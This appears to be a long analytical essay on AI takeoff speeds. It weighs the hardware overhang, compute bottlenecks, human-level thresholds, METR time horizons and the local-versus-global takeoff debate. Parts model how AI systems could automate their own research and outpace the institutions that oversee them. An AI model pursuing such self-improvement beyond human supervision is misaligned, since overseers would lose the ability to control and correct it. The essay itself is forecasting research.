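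The table shows how much these omissions could matter. The adjustments are illustrations, not measurements.

| Assumption | Copies |
|---|---|
| The original example | 520,000 |
| Each copy needs 100 tokens a second | 52,000 |
| Memory limits cut the cluster's output to a third | 170,000 |
| Customers and training take 80 per cent of the cluster | 104,000 |
| All three of these together | 3,500 |

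One omission, by contrast, makes the estimated number of copies too low. The 15 trillion tokens cover only the first stage of training, and companies now do a lot of further training in which models practise tasks. If this further training doubled the number of operations, the company would need a cluster twice as large to finish in 100 days, and that cluster could then run twice as many copies.

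### What the revised overhang supports

Even 3,500 tireless researchers would be a large addition to most laboratories, so the revised version gives good support to the claim that the first human-level AI won't be rare for long. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the alternative, in which powerful AI stays scarce because the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive. That is much less likely if anyone who can afford to train such a system can also afford to run thousands of copies, which wouldn't require waiting for a new chip factory.

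The overhang gives much less support to the idea of a jump from nothing. The cluster used to train a model can also run it, even if the model is well below human level, so by the time a human-level model arrives, copies of its predecessor will already be doing much of the research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026 suggests that this has begun. The new model would replace a slightly worse workforce of similar size. The step could still be large if the old model kept getting stuck on tasks that the new one can finish, but then the improvement in ability would cause the jump, and the spare hardware would only make it bigger.

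A large workforce is also not enough to make progress accelerate indefinitely, since that depends on r. The copies would also compete with their own experiments for chips, so half a million of them might achieve much less than one would expect from their number.

The revision also matters for policy, because some people worried about AI have used the overhang as a reason to hurry. They argue that if the smartest AIs always need a large share of the world's hardware, no single breakthrough can release thousands of them at once, and society has time to adapt. Sandberg had already considered trying to remove the software limits on AI early, though he thought this would be very hard. According to If Anyone Builds It, in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the overhang as a reason to hurry, and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Even if Altman was inconsistent, that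 doesn't make the argument wrong. But hurrying can only use up hardware that is sitting idle, not the surplus that each training run leaves behind. A model trained on twice as much text in the same 100 days would leave room for twice as many copies.

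## The assumption that compute is not a bottleneck

In the intelligence explosion scenario Yudkowsky described in 2013, an AI reinvests its gains on short timescales "without the need to build new chip factories first". The AI never stops to test whether its rewritten software is better than the old.

Testing uses much of the computing power in AI research. People can seldom tell whether a new training method will work just by thinking about it, so they train one model with it and another without it, and compare the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. However many AI researchers a company could run, they would have to share its chips with their experiments.

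Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains why critics think limited compute could stop an explosion. Once a company runs its experiments as efficiently as it can, extra researchers add very little. Progress might still continue at the high speed it had reached if ideas didn't get harder to find. But each discovery takes more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed stock of chips slows.

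### How well thinking can replace experiments

The objection depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that buys the cheapest mix of the two will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by σ per cent. Labour and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with buses and bus drivers.

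Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the standard formula for a constant elasticity:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research output, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ·L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, K stays at 1, and L rises from 1 to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponents are −1 and F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), which is just under 2. If σ is 1, F is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If σ is 2, F = (0.5 + 0.5·√1,000)², or about 266.

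| Elasticity (σ) | Rise in research output from 1,000 times the labour | Most that unlimited labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.71 | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 266-fold | No limit |

In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI noted that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, and borrowed one from American manufacturing, where it is about 0.7 for labour and capital. If σ is similar for AI research, then on today's chips the research could never go more than about six times as fast as it does now. Epoch AI concluded that a software explosion would end before software became even ten times as efficient. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

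### The effect on the research return

Most estimates of r, including Tadepalli's, leave this problem out. Whitfill and Wu worked out when an explosion can happen on a fixed stock of chips, and their conditions are easy to restate in terms of r:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, which is the usual condition.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − γ) must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough as long as ideas keep getting harder to find.

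In the last case, an explosion is possible only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu found this fairly implausible. It would also mean that a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho asked whether the returns to research are high enough for a singularity. They concluded from mixed evidence that this is possible. Whitfill and Wu pointed out that this analysis applies only where σ is above 1, the case most favourable to an explosion.

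An explosion is already much harder in the middle case, where σ is 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put computing power at about two-thirds of research spending and used that share for γ, which in this case divides every estimate of r by three. Their central estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its range from 3.21 to 1.07. Forethought also assumed a σ of 1 in its earlier report but judged the returns comfortably high enough, so people can agree about σ and still disagree about the explosion.

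### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the amount of computing power used for research and its rental price. They then measured how strongly computing power per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of computing power.

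The estimated σ was 2.58, which makes the two inputs easy substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. The input that matters is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which depends on its research computing power divided by the computing power of a full training run. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that neither input can replace the other, as with buses and their drivers.

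The conflict comes from two opposite changes in prices. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from wages towards computing power. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so it looks as if the companies were replacing people with a cheaper alternative. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power even as experiments became more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

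Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The size of the ratio matters only if it changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did. The assumption weakens the second version most, because there it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance and puts almost the same quantity on both sides of the equation.

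The first version is not very stable either. Whitfill and Wu described their checks as giving similar results, but when they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The new value is below 1, the line between substitutes and complements, but too close to it to tell the two apart.

### Spending on AI researchers

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement, with seven others, and it calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues tried instead to measure the strength of the whole loop. They calculated that progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by about 15 per cent. After a rise of 16 points, Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them four times as productive.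 That is only about 9 per cent a point, and the paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high.

Computing power for experiments affects this calculation because it takes up part of the research budget. The smaller the share a company spends on running AI researchers, the less it gains from making them smarter. In one version of the model, the gain per point is that share multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. Reaching 15 per cent would therefore take about half of all research spending at the high end of the range and all of it at the low end, so experiments and staff would have to take a much smaller part of the budget than they probably do now. The range comes from a 2023 study and may be out of date.

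That may be starting to happen. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though it didn't give the starting share. If AI labour keeps getting cheaper and still takes a growing share of spending, that would suggest a σ above 1. But the share could also have grown just because AI had become good enough to use.

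### Smarter researchers and smaller experiments

Cleverer workers often improve research much more than they improve a factory's output. Forethought argues that estimates of σ from manufacturing therefore understate what AI researchers could achieve. They could pick better ideas, stop failing experiments early, and make every part of the process more efficient. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their level of the field were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but counting workers does leave out improvements in their quality.

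Manufacturing estimates also come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change means extrapolating far beyond the data. Given time, industries reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, which raises σ. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

Forethought's "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?" concludes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that differences within this range matter little early on. They matter more than that, because with compute held fixed, a thousandfold rise in labour achieves only a third as much at 0.83 as at 1. The paper puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent, counting only a rise of at least 100,000-fold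 in effective training compute within a year.

Its most important argument is that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs therefore grow in proportion to software efficiency, A. Since doubling both inputs in the formula doubles output, F(A·K, A·L) = A·F(K, L) for any value of the elasticity σ, and an explosion again requires only that r is above 1.

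The argument works if experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability, but not if they have to keep up with the frontier. Better algorithms make full training runs more efficient by the same proportion, so the two gains cancel out, as Chan and colleagues note. A company with enough research computing power for one full training run can still run only one full-size experiment, however good its software gets.

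The company could still learn to draw conclusions from smaller experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, it can run a thousand of them in place of one full-size experiment. When σ is below 1, an explosion can be sustained only if the necessary size keeps shrinking as software improves. Each time software efficiency doubles, the size must shrink by about 31 per cent if r is 1.89, or about 48 per cent if r is 1.07. Researchers already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, but nobody has shown that they can keep reducing the necessary size at these rates.

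Forethought adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against a severe worldwide bottleneck. It is weaker for any single company, since leading companies have bought a growing share of the chips and may have kept their own number of experiments steady.

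Some improvements also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that better algorithms raised the efficiency of pretraining by about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If software progress depends on training runs getting larger, estimates of r from the past decade are too high for a period of fixed computing power. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers wanted large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for different algorithms.

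*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* objects more broadly to arguing about σ, because the elasticity describes how inputs combine at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on how today's ideas affect tomorrow's research. According to the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu's main disagreement with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects a faster takeoff, is over how much a growing stock of ideas makes AI researchers more effective. Nobody can measure this effect yet, and it has no close historical precedent.

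### The time it takes to train a model

A company with plenty of computing power would still have to wait for its training runs to finish. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A high elasticity of substitution (σ) doesn't remove this limit, because σ describes how well more of one input can make up for less of another.

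Forethought expects more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs progressively. This should help, but if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can either train an equally good model in half the time or put twice the effective computing power into a model that takes just as long to train, not both.

Suppose the company wants each run to be shorter and also to have more effective computing power, starting from a run of 90 days. To halve the length of each run while doubling its effective computing power, the company has to make its software four times as efficient each time. Ten further runs would take just under 90 days in total, and the last would have about a thousand times the effective computing power of the original. But software efficiency would have to rise about a millionfold, which is twice as many doublings as the company would need to reach the same effective computing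 power with 90-day runs.

Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving one model after its main training instead of training a new one from scratch. The approach could avoid many of the long waits, though they say it is unclear how far it can go.

### Whether this is an auxiliary assumption

Without a hardware overhang, a takeoff only starts more slowly, but a severe compute bottleneck can leave an AI with almost no return on its reinvested thinking. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour (σ) is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, the first doubling of labour raises output by a third, and the tenth raises it by about 0.1 per cent. High returns to reinvested thinking are half of the hard core, and claiming that returns are high partly means claiming that compute won't be a bottleneck. For a software intelligence explosion, this assumption therefore belongs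 in the core too.

The chip feedback loops described in *Three types of intelligence explosion* limit this conclusion. They could keep the returns to the whole system high even if extra thinking achieved little on fixed chips, though the explosion might then no longer be fast.

The strength of the bottleneck also matters. At a σ of 0.83, research could in principle reach 32 times its present speed, which would fit a year of progress into about eleven days. Diminishing returns would eventually slow it down, but by then AI might have advanced too far for institutions to keep up. With a bottleneck that mild, a fast takeoff could still happen even without a self-sustaining explosion. An analyst can't tell by logic alone whether this assumption belongs in the hard core or the protective belt, because the answer depends on σ, which nobody has measured well.

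The assumption has not yet been tested. AI companies have kept buying more chips, so nobody has seen what a huge increase in research labour does when computing power stays fixed.

A randomised experiment could come close to showing whether compute is a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues proposed randomising both labour and computing power across teams. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggested using AI labour instead, or asking managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

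Doubling labour, however, changes output too little to settle the matter. With equal weights and fixed computing power, it raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, and a manager guessing at the effect could easily miss the difference. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 30-fold if it is 2, but only AI labour makes an experiment of that size affordable.

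A company could give some teams a hundred times as many AI researchers as others, keep every team's budget for experiments the same, and pay for running the AIs from a separate budget. It would measure how much each team improved training efficiency, then check the improvements in a much larger training run. It would also have to repeat the experiment with a larger target model and the same budgets. If the extra researchers achieved much less the second time, that would support the version in which experiments have to grow as frontier models do. Few organisations besides the leading AI companies could afford the much larger training run.

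## The assumption of a human-level threshold

An AI can use spare chips for research only once it is good enough to do research. Early advocates of fast takeoff expected it to become good enough abruptly, after a small improvement somewhere near human ability.

Their best-known reason was the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95 per cent of their DNA and their brains have much the same layout, yet only people build nuclear reactors. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees gained little from the first increase, but humans took over the planet after the second. If developers keep enlarging their AI models, one enlargement might likewise matter far more than all the earlier ones.

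In 2008 Yudkowsky called the gap between humans and chimpanzees only a light suggestion of a threshold. The two lineages separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to build up, so the human advantage might be the sum of many changes. He also noted that evolution can't have added a part the brain needed in order to work, because every ancestor had to survive without it. Anyone who believes in a small final change therefore has to say what it was. His candidates were the brain's ability to model and control itself, and a change in motivation, such as more curiosity. The second would undermine the fast-takeoff forecast. If chimpanzees mainly lack the inclination to use the brains they have, developers could give an AI that inclination early on. It would then be more useful at every stage, with no jump near human level.

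Another argument is that people tend to picture intelligence on too narrow a scale, with a dull person at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both redrew the scale to include mice and chimpanzees, which puts the dull person and Einstein very close together. An AI that took decades to get from mouse to dull person might pass Einstein soon afterwards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200, which also takes a year, transforms society.

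This argument doesn't need a threshold. The AI improves at a constant rate and crosses the human range quickly because the range is narrow. Mathematics has roughly followed this pattern, since leading models went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years.

Yudkowsky was most willing to predict a jump at the point where an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do. He guessed that the AI would reach this point around when its design became as deep as a human mind. He admitted that he didn't trust the intuition behind this guess, but had nothing better to go on. The prediction defines the threshold by one skill, and only the guess about timing connects that skill to general human ability.

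### Christiano's case for a gradual approach

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the opposing case in 2018. He argued that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would be easier to build and would change the world almost as much, so large effects should come before the decisive system. He forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 25 years. He expected growth to pass through about 19 per cent, the rate that doubles output in four years, before reaching 100 per cent.

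*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's reasoning, notes that his gradual, or "slow", takeoff is still much faster than in any mainstream view. Christiano also gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance and accepted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to his rule.

Christiano thought the chimpanzee comparison was the best argument on the other side, but a weak one. Natural selection did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, so it could miss a simple change that would have made them much better at science. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump. AI companies want useful systems and constantly look for such changes, so they should miss fewer of them.

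Quintin Pope offers a more specific explanation of the human jump in capability in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it dies with them, and only small genetic changes carry over. Humans began to pass on what they had learned, which ended an enormous waste. AI development never had this waste, because developers train models on what people have already written down. This seems a good reason not to expect the same jump again, though AI development could have another large waste that nobody has noticed.

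In 2021 Yudkowsky replied that natural selection hadn't selected for skill at nuclear physics either. It shaped brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same brains could also do physics. He concluded that for some designs a small change brings a huge range of new abilities, and that AI developers might come across one. He accepted that the path should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for general ability.

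He also denied that a system with 95 per cent of the right ideas must have even 10 per cent of the effect. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. The first reactor in Chicago was almost the same machine an hour before it became self-sustaining, but it wasn't much use then. A reactor with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one at 1.001.

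The reactor example supports his argument less than it seems to. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times the size of the last, their number takes about 693 generations to double. If each generation were a month-long round of AI research, doubling would take 58 years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* also questions the comparison, because a reactor constantly loses neutrons, whereas an AI that improves itself keeps the improvement.

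### The Olympiad bet

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name anything in the near future that they would forecast differently. This was surprisingly hard because they agreed about most of the years before a takeoff. Christiano expected trends to continue smoothly into the takeoff, while Yudkowsky expected them to continue until the takeoff interrupted them. They did disagree about whether the world economy would double within four years before the end of the world, but Yudkowsky could not collect on that bet if he won.

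Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school mathematicians. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 per cent. Christiano also gave AI less than a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem.

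Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company's system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access. Christiano later confirmed the outcome.

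Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so on this evidence alone his credibility relative to Christiano's should double. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If every AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 0.92 and Yudkowsky had given it 0.84. Christiano said in advance that losing would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30 per cent to 50. But he warned that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

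AI reached gold earlier than Christiano expected, but in steps. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, including one harder than any that the new systems solved in 2025. Five of the 2025 problems were unusually easy for the contest. The sixth was very hard, and neither system got the right answer. Epoch AI thinks the main advance was reliability, since the systems had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved. Yudkowsky was therefore closer on the date, which was all the bet covered, but the route to gold looks more like the one Christiano described.

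### Uneven abilities

The threshold argument assumes that an AI reaches human level at a particular time, but AI didn't develop that way. Even at the Olympiad, both systems solved the problem that people found easiest but had trouble with its geometry. A person can see that one line must run along a side of a triangle and finish the main step in a sentence, while both systems needed paragraphs of algebra.

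AI research shows the same pattern. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models, according to OpenAI figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same year.

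Nobody can give a date on which AI reached human level, because it passed people in one skill after another over many years. By 2021, Yudkowsky had an answer to this objection. He described systems such as GPT-3 as general in a strangely shallow way, having absorbed a vast number of surface patterns, and he thought nobody had yet found a deeper kind of generality. On this account, AI has not crossed the threshold because it still lacks the deeper kind.

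That may be true, but he gave no test for depth. Without one, a defender can call any AI shallow if it fails to take off, and so move the threshold each time a system reaches it. The older version, which placed the threshold at human ability in general, can't be tested either, because that turned out not to be a single point.

### METR's time horizons

A scale that rises steadily through the human range would show whether AI progress contains a jump. The best-known attempt at one is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then had AI models try the same tasks.

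*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and s is how steeply success falls with length, the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^s)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Suppose that h is 27 hours and s is 1. The AI then has an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, and a 20 per cent chance on tasks that take a person 108 hours. So an AI with a 27-hour horizon can't reliably do three days' work. The 27 hours is the time a person would need, and the AI may finish in a fraction of it.

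The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Greenblatt (2025) gives figures for the period in between in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

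| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year at that rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold | Greenblatt |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | Kinniment and colleagues |

The growth has sped up, but without an obvious break. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and the measure has since risen roughly 400-fold. Greenblatt had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers increased it, and progress sped up but included no very large jumps.

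This favours Christiano's view that the curve is smooth. It also favours fast takeoff, because a smooth curve can be very steep. Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would go from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours in under ten months, and to a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years. Institutions could fall behind progress that fast even without a human-level threshold.

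The smoothness would not have troubled Yudkowsky, who argued in 2021 that after any upheaval somebody can find a measure that had been rising steadily all along, and that nobody can use such measures to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Lewis (2026) makes a related objection in *General capability*, that AI capability has no scale on which every extra unit is the same amount of improvement. Doubling a time horizon from one hour to two may matter much less, or much more, than doubling it from one month to two. The absence of a jump in time horizons is therefore good evidence about performance on METR's tasks, but weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do with that performance.

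The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a shift of that size equals only about four months of progress. The trend could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

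A bigger worry is that ordinary work is messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam found that the gap was growing, which suggests that part of the progress on tests isn't carrying over to real work. A constant 33-fold gap would mean only that performance on real work lagged the tests by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which implies a horizon far shorter than 27 hours.

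### From human level to automated research

Newer advocates of fast takeoff have mostly replaced the human-level threshold with the full automation of AI research, which is where Forethought and Chan and colleagues both begin their main scenarios. An AI can reach this new threshold while remaining worse than people at many other things, so uneven progress is much less of a problem for the fast-takeoff view. The new threshold also keeps the useful part of Yudkowsky's prediction about AI theory but drops his guess that skill at AI theory would arrive along with general human-level ability.

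Amdahl's law also provides a mechanism for the new threshold, because the maximum speedup it allows rises as people do less of the research. Suppose AI finishes its share of the work instantly, and that share starts at 26 per cent and rises by two percentage points a month. Research goes twice as fast after 12 months, ten times as fast after 32 months and a hundred times as fast after 36 and a half months. Automation advances at a constant rate, but most of the acceleration comes in the last few months.

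In practice, limits on experiments and chips would keep the speedup well below a hundredfold, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. But the example shows how AI could improve gradually, as Christiano expects, and still have sudden effects, as Yudkowsky expects. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a similar path, in which early AIs speed up research a little and later ones do the vast majority of it.

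Yudkowsky might object that no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research, because that takes the same general ability as doing all of it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* answers that in some laboratories interns probably do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some of the problems. AI companies have since supplied better evidence, which makes it clear that partial automation is possible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

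Full automation hasn't happened, so the revised threshold hasn't been met. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Anthropic found that Claude did none of its research work with full autonomy. Estimates of when this will change differ widely. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, while OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

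OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision, so it might not count as full automation even if it arrives on time. If no explosion followed, defenders of the threshold could fairly point out that people were still involved. But a company might keep a person in charge of its research indefinitely, and then full automation would never occur, however good the AI became. Christiano's side of the argument suggests a better threshold. A breakthrough that takes 0.001 hours of human labour hardly differs from one that takes none, so forecasters could set the threshold at a very small human share of the work and record it in advance. If AI passed that point and research went no faster, the premise would be refuted, even if a person was still nominally in charge.

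## The assumption of a single secret project

One company might automate its research well before any other, or several might do it within weeks of one another. Early advocates of fast takeoff mostly expected a single secret project to get far ahead of all its rivals.

In 2013 Yudkowsky listed what the most extreme version of this local takeoff would involve. He also sketched the opposite extreme, a global takeoff in which a whole economy of AIs improves together. The last column of the table is a judgement of how far each local condition held in late 2026.

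| Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff | Local condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs differ so much that projects can't cheaply share improvements | Designs converge, and AIs trade improvements freely | Refuted |
| Leading projects don't publish most of their research | Innovators earn more by selling a discovery than by hiding it | Partly held |
| There are few leading projects | There are a great many | Held |
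| One project's AI becomes self-sustaining through a basic algorithmic improvement that no rival has | Each AI improves mainly through the work of all the others | Untriggered |
| The AI can spread onto more hardware and still act as one mind | Large minds split into parts with their own goals | Untriggered |
| A late spike in ability makes a seven-day lead unbridgeable | Powerful technologies appear gradually and in many places | Untriggered |

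### Hanson's case for small leads

In the 2008 debate, Hanson's main example was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help improve one another. His team built a working hypertext system and, in 1968, first showed the public a computer mouse. Few teams have had such a head start, yet the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

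Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. They shrink when information leaks or competitors share standards. In Hanson's reading of history, one form of life eliminated every other, but the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

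Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

His 2013 paper illustrates the dispute with two comparisons. China's economy was then growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had produced. Human ancestors, by contrast, kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. A local takeoff therefore requires improvements in AI to stay inside one company, as genes stay inside a species.

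By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved somewhat towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he now found a global takeoff "not completely unthinkable". He still expected a local takeoff, mostly because he expected very high returns to reinvested thinking.

### Similar designs and close rivals

A smaller reason for his view was the variety of AI designs in 2013, which has largely disappeared. The leading language models are all built around the transformer, and even departures from the standard design spread. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", meaning that it runs some of its layers more than once. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the company Thinking Machines released a looped transformer on 20 November 2026 with open weights, which anyone can download. The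 model is small and far from the frontier, but the general idea is clearly not a secret.

Yudkowsky was right about one detail, that it would be easier for an AI to relearn lessons from a large dataset than to trade pieces of its mind with another AI. Companies can't paste part of one language model into a different one, but they can train a model on text written by a rival's model. This form of relearning, called distillation, turned out to be a fairly cheap way to copy what the rival's model can do.

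There are still only a few leading projects, as he supposed, but they are close in capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the models that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released in November and December 2025 scored 155, 153 and 152, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. The lead then changed hands repeatedly. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161, overtaking OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, ProPakistani reported. OpenAI regained first place with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

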